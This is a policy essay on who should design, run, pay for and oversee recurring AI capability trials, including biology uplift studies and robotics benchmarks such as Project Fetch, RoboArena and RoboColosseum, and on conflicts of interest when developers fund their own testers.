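Experts also vary widely in ability, so two randomly chosen groups of 20 may differ in ability before the trial starts. One solution is to have each person do one task with AI and another of similar difficulty without it. Half would use AI first, in case people improve with practice. The trial then needs fewer people because each expert's work with AI is compared with their own work without it.

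A study from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights shows why the order matters. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with limited scientific training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any improvement could have come from the extra day. The study avoided this problem when it compared people who started with the model against people who started without it. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks.

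In that study, Gupta and colleagues also set a maximum level of training for volunteers in all four fields and a minimum in every field except nuclear. For biology, volunteers needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. A long series of trials needs limits like these, because otherwise a change in who volunteers could be mistaken for a change in the models.

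With limited money, it is sensible to keep a novice trial running on a fixed schedule and start small expert pilots beside it. The novice trial already has a tested method, and delaying it until researchers solve the problems of expert trials would leave them with nothing to compare the next generation of models against.

### Finding people to run them

Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people, especially people who are good at operations. Someone has to find a laboratory, order supplies, get ethical approval, recruit and pay volunteers, and keep the two groups apart. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

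He is less worried about money. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, $2.9 million, so a $1.9 million trial is within the usual range. Benchmarks are cheaper to reuse, but he argues that they lose much of their value when models overtake experts, often within months. $1.9 million is also a small sum for any large developer or government.

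An earlier funding round supports his view that money alone is not enough. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about two calls for proposals she issued in late 2023. One was for realistic benchmarks for AI agents. It drew many applications and funded several tests, including Cybench, which companies now use to assess hacking ability. The other was for other kinds of evidence, such as surveys and randomised trials, and drew much less interest. She said its main product was a panel of experts and forecasters who make regular predictions about AI.

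Cotra's explanation was that it is harder to think of good ways to measure AI outside benchmarks. That may be less true now, because in 2023 models had not yet beaten experts on most biology tests, so fewer researchers saw why a laboratory trial was necessary, and nobody had shown how to run a large one. The shortage of experienced staff will probably last longer. A university laboratory can write a benchmark alongside its other work, but it can't easily supervise 150 participants for eight weeks.

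A regular series would ease this shortage, because people who run one trial could go straight on to the next. If the team breaks up after each grant, its successors have to work out afresh how to block chatbots, hide from scorers who used AI and judge the difficulty of a task. A six-month cycle would still be tight for four people. They would be analysing one round while recruiting for another, so the group would need a second team or enough staff to divide the work.

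Active Site said in February that it was committed to repeating and refining the trial, and it was recruiting scientists and operations staff. As of November 2026, neither it nor any other independent group appears to have published a second round. A group that had repeated the 2025 trial every six months would have completed two more by then.

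## The case for dividing the work by risk and secrecy

No organisation considered so far has everything a continuing trial needs, and some researchers think none of them should do all the work. They think it should be divided according to how serious the risk is and how much secret information the test involves.

Two publications make this case in detail. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studmies how other industries divide such work between governments and private firms. The policy memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adapts part of the first paper's framework to the design of AI tests. Merlin Stein, Robert Trager and Amin Oueslati worked on both, so the publications are closer to one argument than to two independent ones.

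### Aircraft and radio devices

Stein and colleagues examined nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They use "audit" broadly, to include testing a product. They divide an audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In a capability trial, these stages are designing the trial, running it and interpreting the results.

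Civil aircraft are at one extreme. Officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration take part in all three stages, although outside organisations collect some of the evidence. The agency also delegates some work to outsiders and supervises them. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 of its staff do this work, about 86% of them in technical jobs. These staff can demand information from a manufacturer at any time.

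Devices that use radio frequencies are at the other end. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence about each device, and the government only checks the auditors. There are too many devices for officials to examine each one, and a faulty one usually does little harm to anyone else. The researchers estimate that about eight government staff are involved.

They explain the difference mainly by how critical an audit is. An audit is more critical if a failure could badly harm people outside the company, if the risk is poorly understood, if the company's claims are expensive to check, or if the evidence is sensitive. The number of companies also matters, since officials can test the products of six firms more easily than those of 600.

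A government can therefore choose an auditor in three steps. It first asks how critical the audit is. If the audit is highly critical, independence matters most, and a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. If not, efficiency matters more, so the government next finds out who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them quickly. Finally, it matches these needs to a type of auditor: a public body, a private auditor appointed by one, a private auditor chosen by the company, or the company's own staff.

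For AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in evaluations that concern critical risks, require access to a model's inner workings and involve sensitive information. Private firms under public supervision could run benchmarks and most audits of a company's management and security.

A laboratory trial with novices falls between these groups. It concerns a critical risk, but the volunteers use the model through an ordinary chat window and need no secret information. One of the paper's rules would let a company choose its own auditor only if people understand the risk well and the test follows a standard procedure. Laboratory trials don't yet meet either condition, so a developer should not choose who judges the result.

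Secrecy is a poor guide to who does the testing in the nine cases, and the cost of checking is a better one. In their appendix, Stein and colleagues rate information as highly sensitive for radio devices and for the cybersecurity of power grids, where outside auditors do much of the work. They give a low rating to medical software, which a government agency examines itself. Aircraft and medical software are the only products they rate as having a high cost of checking, because auditors have to try them out in use, and governments are heavily involved in both. A laboratory trial is expensive for the same reason, which is an argument for a public role even when nothing about the trial is secret.

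Nine cases are too few to separate these causes, however, and some of the ratings are crude. For example, the researchers measured public concern by counting Google News results. They also acknowledge that they describe how governments divide the work but did not measure whether the division is effective.

### How many officials it would take

Stein and colleagues estimated how many officials carry out or supervise audits in seven of the American regimes. They then scaled the figures to an AI industry with annual revenue of $25 billion, the estimated size of the American industry in 2024.

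| Regime | Officials | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

One published estimate, presented as rough, is that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of auditing staff if AI risks stay high and a few companies dominate the industry. The nuclear figure is especially weak because it comes from dividing 36 officials by an estimated $360 million market for nuclear cybersecurity. Those inputs would give 2,500 staff, which is outside the published range. Scaling by revenue is also questionable because, at the aircraft ratio, another $10 billion of revenue would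 call for about 290 more officials even if the companies released no more models.

Laboratory trials would need only a small part of this workforce. Stein and colleagues also collected estimates from 11 specialists at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits. The estimate for testing one model's wider effects on people and society, a category that includes uplift studies, was one to five people for a month in 2024, rising to between 10 and 100 people for a month within three years if the risks proved high. Active Site's four people worked for more than a year, or at least 48 person-months, which is near the middle of the higher range. Two such rounds a year would occupy about eight people full-time. A non-profit could employ that many, so staffing is no reason to reserve these trials for governments.

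### Who should develop a test

Thurnherr and colleagues ask a narrower question. Developing a test, as they use the term, means working out the threat model, writing the tasks, deciding how to get the best out of the AI system and setting the scoring rules. They describe four ways to organise this:

- A government institute can do it alone, which protects secrets and keeps companies at a distance, but is expensive and does nothing to build up other testers.
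- The institute can hire outside experts to work with it. This adds specialist knowledge, at the price of more coordination.
- Public bodies, foundations or companies can give grants to outside groups that work independently. This encourages experiment and replication but makes quality harder to control.
- An AI company can develop the test itself, cheaply and with a lot of expertise, but with a conflict of interest.

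The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing among them, but its numbered lists contain only eight. Its worked examples also cover how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the methods are. Thurnherr and colleagues recognise that developing, conducting and interpreting a test can overlap. Most of the criteria also apply to running a laboratory trial, but some become much more demanding.

| Criterion | Developing an uplift study | Running it in a laboratory |
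|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Biologists who understand the danger | Also staff who can supervise volunteers safely |
| Clearance | Needed if the design uses classified information | Needed by everyone who sees that information |
| Urgency | Favours whoever can write the test fastest | Favours whoever already has a laboratory and a tested method |
| Incentives | Designers should want to prevent the harm | More important, because the same people may supervise and score |
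| Model access | Usually none | Needed throughout, with the version kept unchanged |
| Cost | Relatively low, according to the memo | $1.9 million for Active Site |
| Expertise in the method | Knowing how to get good answers from a model | Also recruitment, random assignment and blind scoring |
| Ease of checking | Officials can read the documentation | Officials may have to watch, since repeating a trial is expensive |

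The first step in sorting organisations is to rule out those that lack the skills, clearance, access or money for the work. The second is to choose the most suitable of the rest, based on which would be quickest and which are independent enough for a risk this serious. If a capable organisation has the wrong incentives, the choice also depends on whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how soon.

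### Sorting a novice trial with harmless materials

A trial like Active Site's, in which beginners learn laboratory skills on harmless materials, uses no classified information, so an organisation could run it without security clearance. But running it takes practical skill, which rules out METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire because they specialise in testing AI systems on computers. SecureBio has the biological knowledge but might need a partner to supervise 150 volunteers.

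Developers remain candidates to run these trials because they can hire a laboratory and staff. Governments with a public laboratory, such as Los Alamos, are also still candidates, as are independent groups able to borrow a model that has no safeguards.

Developers are unsuitable to run these trials because a falsely reassuring result would benefit the company but could harm many people outside it. The memo allows an exception if officials could detect a faulty test. Officials could check a good deal from a registered plan and the volunteers' records, but they might not notice poor training or careless supervision unless they were present.

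Governments and independent groups are both separate enough from the developers, so the choice between them depends on speed. Active Site already has a method that works and would probably start sooner than a government institute. The government would still be useful as the customer, because it could commission several years of trials and set their dates.

This is close to the memo's answer for uplift studies that use unclassified information. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies fund several outside groups, and possibly require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They note that a model could help an attacker in many uncertain ways, which is a reason to fund more than one group, but also that few people are good at developing biosecurity evaluations. Several small trials would each have too few volunteers to detect a modest effect, so it would be better to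 fund one large series first and add others as more people learn to run them.

### Sorting a trial of experts that uses classified information

Suppose intelligence officials know roughly what skills and equipment a hostile group has, and want to find out whether an AI system would make up for what the group lacks. They need a trial in which teams of trained biologists, some with the AI system and some without, work on a comparable problem.

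The need for security clearance rules out most candidates. Independent groups and most third-party evaluators are ineligible because their staff cannot see the threat information. Some employees of AI companies could obtain clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues consider large-scale classified work difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material. Developers therefore cannot design the trial, and a government institute without a secure laboratory cannot run it alone. That leaves defence and national laboratories, with help from government-cleared outside experts.

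These laboratories need the developer to supply a new model and may not know how to get the best performance from it. For highly critical evaluations, Stein and colleagues suggest a team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the AI company. The company's staff could prepare the model and train the participants without learning which group the task represents, and they should not take part in scoring.

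Only government candidates remain for the second step, so they differ little in independence. Checking is harder because, under the memo's plan, a public body is meant to notice a faulty test, and here a public body has run the test. A second government laboratory with its own cleared staff should therefore review the design and the scores.

Brundage and colleagues report that governments often already specialise in risks that match their national priorities and security expertise.

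But Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for clearances, since much of the work on biological risk can use non-sensitive tasks. A government could also keep the secret part of a trial small by having an independent group prepare a list of harmless tasks, from which officials could choose the most relevant without explaining why. Their choice might reveal something about the threat, but far less than the intelligence behind it would.

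The sorting suggests the following division of the jobs, leaving payment aside.

| Job | Novice trial | Expert trial |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Government, after public consultation | Intelligence and biosecurity officials |
| Designing | Independent group | Government laboratory and cleared experts |
| Supplying the model | Developer | Developer |
| Running | Independent group | Government laboratory |
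| Interpreting | Independent group, with outside reviewers | Government laboratory, with a second one reviewing |
| Publishing | Independent group | Government, in summary |
| Acting on the result | Developer and government | Developer and government |

Neither publication properly assigns the last job. Stein and colleagues leave enforcement out of their analysis for brevity, though they recommend that developers commit in advance to the specific actions they will take in response to specific results.

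### Nobody has to begin

Dividing the work this way can leave each organisation waiting for another to act. The independent group needs a contract, the developer needs a request for its model, and the government institute may need instructions from ministers. Licensed verification organisations would not solve this problem. Kalkar and colleagues think these organisations should not decide for themselves which risks require regulation, partly to ease fears of ideological capture.

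The law seldom requires anyone to start these trials. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models. Outside the European Union, they found no binding requirement for developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the evaluation bodies they found also lacked the power to act on their own findings. The sample excludes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

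Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to develop certain tests, publish guidelines on which tests they expect, and negotiate access to models on behalf of outside groups. Governments could also pay for specific projects over the next two to four years, until a market for testing develops. But most of these measures make it easier to start a trial without obliging anyone to do so, and a company could meet a duty to develop a test without ever repeating it. A continuing trial needs one public body with a legal duty to commission each round by a set date, whoever does the other jobs.

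Splitting the jobs can also leave the people who run a trial with little control over it. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. They also found cases of "execution without design", in which an institute ran tests that others designed. These tests ran on computers, but a laboratory group could be in the same position if it received a finished design and needed permission to publish. Its contract should give it a say in the method and the right to publish.

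There may also be too few qualified organisations to share the work. Charnock and colleagues expect that embedded assessments alone could draw evaluators' staff away from research and pre-release tests. Whenever a job passes from one team to another, the second team needs good records from the first. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about independent third-party tests, which policymakers can scrutinise only if the testers document them well.

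### Criteria that conflict

The memo's criteria can point to different organisations. If a risk could cause harm soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues want the quickest organisation to develop one. If preventing the harm is especially important and private testers have other incentives, they want accountable public bodies to do more. Biological weapons could meet both conditions, and the quickest organisation might be the developer with the most to lose. The memo gives no weights for resolving such conflicts. Thurnherr and colleagues say they did not intend it as a detailed algorithm, and that several criteria depend on questions researchers have not studied enough.

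Stein and colleagues' numbers don't settle the matter. The researchers score each industry's conditions from 1 to 3 and take the average, which gives every factor equal weight. Company accounts score 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it might belong near the bottom of the range or above nuclear cybersecurity. A government would have to know how dangerous AI is before it could use the score, and finding that out is one purpose of the trials. The researchers would presumably reply that uncertainty itself makes an audit more critical, which favours public involvement until the evidence improves.

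A government could avoid some of these conflicts by setting minimum standards before it compares candidates. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, does this for tests, counting a test as suitable only if it provides a minimum amount of information about the risk. A government could likewise require whoever interprets a trial to meet a fixed standard of independence, even if a less independent organisation would be faster or cheaper. It would then choose among the organisations that meet the standard on the basis of speed and cost.

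### Lessons from industries with settled standards

AI testing has few detailed requirements set in advance, unlike aircraft inspection. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of a meeting held by the British defence think tank, reports that there is still no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards.

Stein and colleagues see the lack of standards for AI tests as a reason for governments to do more testing themselves at first. They argue that public bodies in aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical products learned from continued access to companies' information. This helped them write more standardised guidelines and, over time, pass some of the auditing to private firms.

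That is a reasonable answer for the method of a trial. After a few rounds, a government could specify the volunteers' training, the difficulty of the tasks and the scoring rules, then let other organisations compete to run the next trials. In laboratory trials, though, Active Site, an independent group, has published more of the early lessons than any government has. Officials would learn faster by working with it than by repeating its mistakes. Even with a standard method, ministers and legislators would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

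## Whether robotics needs a different arrangement from biology

Most robot tests need a different arrangement from biology trials because they carry less risk and require less secrecy. A video of a robot arm closing a laptop would not help an attacker, so the testers don't need security clearance and can let anyone check their scoring. A failed attempt usually damages only the robot and the objects around it. Biology trials such as Active Site's also measure what people can do with AI's help, whereas most robot tests measure what the AI system does by itself. These robot tests need machines and operators instead of 150 volunteers.

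The reason for testing is often different too. People test robots on tasks such as folding towels to get early notice that AI is becoming able to do physical work, and few fear that the tasks themselves could cause a disaster.

### Measuring factories as well as robots

Ajeya Cotra explained in her 80,000 Hours interview why this matters for AI risk. AI already helps companies write better AI software, but the software runs on chips, and the chips come from factories whose machines come from other factories. If AI systems and robots could do all this work, human labour would no longer limit how fast they multiplied. Cotra thinks that AI systems better than any expert at computer work might control enough machinery to do it all within a year or two, though she is very uncertain about the timing.

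She proposes measuring output in the places that have adopted AI most. A solar panel factory, for example, could measure how much faster it makes panels or how much better they are. She most wants to track the chain that produces AI: software, chip design, chip manufacturing and the making of chip equipment. For each link, she would collect adoption figures, workers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up, and results from randomised trials. She cites as an example a METR trial in which AI slowed software developers down.

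A factory could run such a trial fairly easily. Suppose a solar panel maker has eight production lines and plans to give all of them AI tools within a year. It could draw lots to decide which four get the tools in January and which four in July, then compare their output and defects in the months between. Comparing factories that use AI with those that don't would be less reliable, because well-run factories may adopt it first.

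The main drawback is that the evidence comes late, because a manufacturer has to buy and install equipment and train its staff before output changes. Cotra says that faster discoveries inside an AI company would be a very late but very clear sign of danger, and the same is probably true of factory output. Robot trials can provide earlier evidence because they measure what a model can do before anyone has rebuilt a factory to use it.

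### Anthropic's robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot. Only one team could use Claude. Each team had a day to make its robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally without any human steering.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that a team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and a team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, because some online instructions were wrong. The team without Claude got so stuck that the organisers gave it a hint, but it was faster at writing a control program and tracking the robot's position.

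Two teams are too few for a reliable estimate of uplift. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool, which probably exaggerated the difference. Anthropic acknowledges both problems.

The sequel is more useful as an early warning. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. Opus 4.1, the model from August 2025, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

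Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot into position behind the ball but could not control the push, which a researcher with more robotics experience managed to program. The robot's own software handled the walking, so the exercise provides little evidence of how well a model can control individual joints.

Ilie and colleagues kept the robot and most of the tasks the same, as a continuing trial should. But they recruited no new human teams, so the second round shows how much better the models have become at working alone, not how much they now help people. Anthropic ran both rounds itself and has not set a fixed schedule for more.

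### Trials outside the big developers

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a study by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical settings, tested planning separately from dexterity. Language models controlled a simple wheeled robot with no arms to deliver butter in an office. They had to find the right package, notice that the recipient had moved and wait for confirmation that he had taken the butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its attempts. People steering the same robot through a web page averaged 95%.

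Each model had five attempts at each of six tasks, or 30 in all. Gemini therefore succeeded 12 times, only one more than the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.1. The gap between the models and people is much more convincing. Sharrock and colleagues say they want to give society time to prepare for widespread robots, but Andon Labs does not appear to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

RoboArena is closer to a continuing trial. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set it up at seven universities that all had the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranges a scene, makes up a task and runs two robot models one after the other without knowing which is which, then scores them and picks the better one. A central server turns these choices into a ranking. The first round had 612 comparisons of seven models. American defence and science agencies, Amazon, the Toyota Research Institute and public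 bodies in Canada and South Korea helped fund the work.

The network has kept going. RoboArena released data in August 2025 and February 2026, and *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a listing by the data company Claru, gives a total of 3,883 evaluation sessions by July.

The largest trial so far, reported in *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. It included 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, parks, food courts and factories. The trial tested three general-purpose models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) and five models built for robots, using a cheap single arm, a research arm, a pair of arms and a humanoid.

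| Trial | Who ran it | Size | Does it repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Fetch | Anthropic | Eight people in 2025, then one model three times in 2026 | Twice so far |
| Butter-Bench | Andon Labs | Six models with 30 attempts each | Apparently not |
| RoboArena | Seven universities and the chip company NVIDIA | 612 comparisons in the first round | Yes, as volunteers add comparisons |
| RoboColosseum | Universities, with the companies Hugging Face and BitRobot | 5,699 comparisons in 41 days | First round only, though the network is growing |

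It is less clear who paid for Butter-Bench and RoboColosseum.

The general-purpose models did surprisingly well in RoboColosseum. In 901 comparisons with specialised models, the general-purpose model got further with the task 394 times, the specialised one did 265 times, and they tied 242 times. Anthropic also says Claude's progress with the robot dog came from general improvements, not a special effort on robotics. So anybody watching only the robotics companies would miss some of the progress.

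None of the eight systems exceeded a 13% success rate on unfamiliar tasks in any of the six categories, which included stacking objects and using tools. The success rate fell from 30.7% on the easiest tasks to 0.4% on the hardest, so the overall figures depend heavily on which tasks the evaluators chose.

The specialised models did far better after the researchers trained them on 100 demonstrations of each task. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 84% of attempts on the research arm and almost 94% on the pair of arms. These figures are more relevant than the 13% for early notice of factory automation, because a factory repeats the same job thousands of times and can easily record 100 demonstrations. However, few factories would accept the research arm's failure rate of about one in six.

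### How many attempts a fair comparison needs

Suppose one robot model succeeds at a task 60% of the time and another 70%. With the formula and standards used for the biology trials, the number of attempts each model needs is

n = 7.85 × [(0.6 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.3)] ÷ (0.1)² ≈ 353

At five minutes per attempt, including putting everything back, this takes about 29 hours for each model. One robot could test both models in a week and a half of eight-hour days. This is much easier than finding hundreds of novices for a laboratory trial. A robot arm also doesn't improve with practice unless somebody retrains its model.

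But those 29 hours cover only one task. Testing one model on 20 tasks would take about 590 hours, and testing eight models would take about 4,700, so researchers run far fewer attempts. Nguyen and colleagues gave each trained model 25 attempts at each task, which is enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from one of roughly 92%, but not from one of 70%.

Five minutes per attempt is also optimistic when the testers move around. RoboColosseum's comparisons involved about 11,400 attempts in 41 days, with up to 30 full-time operators. Even if only ten operators had worked each day, they would have averaged 28 attempts each, while a working day has room for nearly 100 five-minute attempts. The operators also had other tests to run, but travelling and setting up scenes evidently took much of their time.

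Researchers can rank models with fewer attempts by concentrating on pairs whose order is still uncertain, as RoboColosseum does. Its method reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000. But rankings alone can't be used to foresee automation, because they could stay the same even if every model became twice as good. A continuing trial therefore also needs to measure success rates on some fixed tasks.

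### Different bodies, untidy scenes and imperfect simulations

Every volunteer in a biology trial can use the same lab setup, but a result from one robot may not apply to another. After training on demonstrations, NVIDIA's model GR00T succeeded in 82% of attempts on RoboColosseum's low-cost arm and 42% on the research arm. Agreement between the model rankings on different robots was only 0.24, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, each robot had its own five tasks, so some of the disagreement may come from the tasks. Running a few identical tasks on every robot that can physically do them would help separate the effect of the robot from that of the tasks.

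Someone also has to reset the scene after every attempt. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a former organiser of a robotics contest at Meta lists this among the burdens that language tests don't have. About 60 teams entered his contest, mostly through a simulation, and the organisers briefly tested only three in a real apartment. He now thinks the contest's $25,000 robot was too expensive and would choose one that costs less than a tenth as much.

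Armnet, a public test station, avoids the resetting problem by having two robot arms press buttons that spring back, so the next attempt can start at once. This works well for buttons, but a test made up only of tasks that reset themselves would leave out those involving spilled water or crumpled clothes.

Robots need supervision because a bad model can break them. RoboArena first runs each new model with a trained evaluator who can step in quickly. In RoboColosseum, operators stopped one model's test after a single attempt and another's after nine. Robots also wear out, and repairs can change how they perform. Testers should rerun an old model after any major repair to check that its score hasn't changed.

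Using AI to judge the results would save labour but add errors. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 automatic judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 in deciding whether a robot had succeeded, where guessing would score 0.5. If such a judge misjudged successes and failures at the same rate, true success rates of 60% and 70% would appear as about 55% and 61%. Detecting this smaller gap would take about 1,300 attempts per model instead of 353, more than tripling the robot time.

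Simulation removes most of these costs. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., 2026) recreates real scenes in software, so people only have to say which of two attempts they prefer. NVIDIA reports that rankings from its own simulated tests correlate strongly with RoboArena's rankings of real robots. If so, simulation is a good way to compare models between rounds of physical trials, much as benchmarks would be used between Righetti's laboratory trials. But friction, lighting and camera positions differ in the real world, so a simulation can rank models correctly and still get their success rates wrong. Only physical trials can show whether a robot is reliable enough for a factory.

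As in biology, a test can understate a model's ability if the testers give the model poor tools. Li and colleagues describe a simulated test in which adding a system for inspecting and repairing failed programs and a library of saved skills raised the success rate from 14% to 62%.

### When a high score is good publicity

A model that does well with a robot is good publicity, so developers have less reason to hide ability in robotics than in biology, and more reason to show only their best attempts. Independent testers are therefore still needed, mainly to catch exaggeration.

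NVIDIA's staff run all the tests for one of its simulated leaderboards, and when they added the company's newest model, it took first place. It may well have deserved first place, but outsiders would trust the result more if someone else had run the test. At RoboArena, some teams that volunteered to assess models often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which can distort a ranking if they abandon some kinds of result more than others.

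A robotics threshold in a developer's safety framework could change these incentives. Anthropic linked Project Fetch to its threshold for models that can automate AI research, and wrote that if models approached that point, it would need to monitor their skill with robots and other hardware. But that skill does not trigger safeguards by itself. Since no result obliges the company to act, it has little reason to pay for hundreds of attempts on several robots when a day in a warehouse gives it a rough idea of their skill.

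It is harder to say what a robotics threshold should require. Blocking dangerous requests makes sense for virology, but a company is unlikely to refuse to help people program robot arms. A duty to report would suit robotics better. For example, a developer could promise to publish the result and notify the government when a model working alone can program an unfamiliar robot to do a set of factory jobs at a stated success rate. This might make companies less willing to report high scores, so an outside group should run the test that decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

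### Universities, a standards body or the developers

Developers have the same advantages in robotics as in biology, and exercises like Project Fetch are cheap enough to repeat for every major model. But each company would choose its own robot as well as its own tasks, so the results would be even harder to compare than in biology.

A national standards body could keep the same tasks for many years. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has experience developing physical tests for robots, such as boards on which they fit pegs, gears and connectors. The standards body wouldn't need to hold the models. *RoboChallenge* (2025) describes ten robots of four types that developers control over the internet while their models stay on their own servers. However, testers using this method can't easily confirm that developers are using the same model every time.

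Testing robots on fixed tasks in one place also has limits. Atreya and colleagues compared RoboArena, which uses varied scenes, with a set of 17 standard tasks and found that RoboArena ranked the seven models more accurately. Developers can also train their models for tasks that never change.

University networks provide the variety, and no single site can easily sway the result. For each comparison that evaluators run, RoboArena gives them one for their own models. But Nguyen and colleagues argue that efforts relying on students and volunteers are hard to sustain, and RoboArena's unfinished comparisons support this. Paying operators, as RoboColosseum does, is a better model for a continuing trial, provided that the money lasts longer than one project.

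The best arrangement for robots is probably a university network with paid operators, which would run new tasks at many sites and a small fixed set on the same machines every six months. A standards body could maintain the fixed set and check the machines. The fixed set could build on existing work. RoboDojo, a 2026 benchmark, already tests models in simulation and on three types of real robot, and *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) cites a study that tracks general-purpose models over time on six of its tasks. Developers would supply their models and accompanying software. Since the tests would involve no secret information about attackers, the network could publish every video and score.

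Factories differ because neither universities nor AI developers have their production figures. A government statistics office could collect the figures from manufacturers and publish totals that do not identify any company. Cotra thinks that sending information only to a small government body would be a mistake, because its staff might not interpret the evidence quickly enough or persuade others to act on it. Published totals would let outside researchers help with both. But she also points out that when an industry has only a few companies, people can guess which one is behind an anonymous figure. The solar panel industry has enough companies to avoid this problem. For the most advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, which Cotra cares about most, the office might have to publish broad ranges or delay the figures by several months.

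## Who should pay, and whether payment biases the findings

A robot-testing network with paid operators and a laboratory that repeats its trial every six months both need funding that lasts longer than a single grant. Whoever provides the money may gain some control over the findings. How much depends on who collects the money, who picks the tester and who can stop the payments after an unwelcome result. A developer that hires its own tester controls all three, and other ways of paying are meant to give some of that control to someone else.

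### Who has paid so far

AI developers have helped pay for some of the best-known independent work in biology, usually through their association, the Frontier Model Forum. Hong and colleagues name three funders of their $1.9 million laboratory trial, but not how much each gave: the Forum, the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. They also thank staff at six companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for help with design and operations.

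The Frontier Model Forum also supports research through a grant programme, the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists two biology benchmarks among its projects: the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

| Work | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | $1.9 million in total |
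| Virology Capabilities Test | AI Safety Fund, at least in part | About $0.4 million (estimated total cost) |
| Bacterial threat benchmark by Nemesys Insights | AI Safety Fund, at least in part | Not stated |
| Los Alamos laboratory trial | The laboratory's own research programme | Not stated |
| UK AISI's work on all risks | The British government | £66 million a year |
| METR's work on all risks | METR, from money it raises | About $71 million in commitments over six months |
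| Faculty's testing at Anthropic | Anthropic | At least $1 billion each from Anthropic and Accenture over five years, for building capacity |

Industry funding has not obviously biased the published findings in developers' favour. The Virology Capabilities Test reported that o3 beat 94% of the virologists, which was an awkward result for developers. The main result of Active Site's trial was more comfortable for them, but the researchers had registered their main measure in advance and published the signs that AI helped a little. However, published work can't show which projects the funders turned down.

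### When the developer hires the tester

A tester that disappoints a client may lose the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

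Brundage and colleagues propose rules to limit conflicts of interest. Auditors' pay should not depend on their findings, lead auditors should own no shares in the company they assess, and people who move between an auditing firm and a company it assesses should observe a cooling-off period. An auditing firm should not depend on one client for much of its income. In other industries, the usual limit is 10% or 15% of annual fees.

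A specialist group would struggle to stay within that limit. If it ran two trials a year for one developer, each costing as much as Active Site's, the developer would pay it $3.8 million, and it would need a total income of at least $25 million to keep that share under 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers. A consultancy as large as Accenture could easily stay within the limit, but big consultancies often sell other services to the companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advice to those companies.

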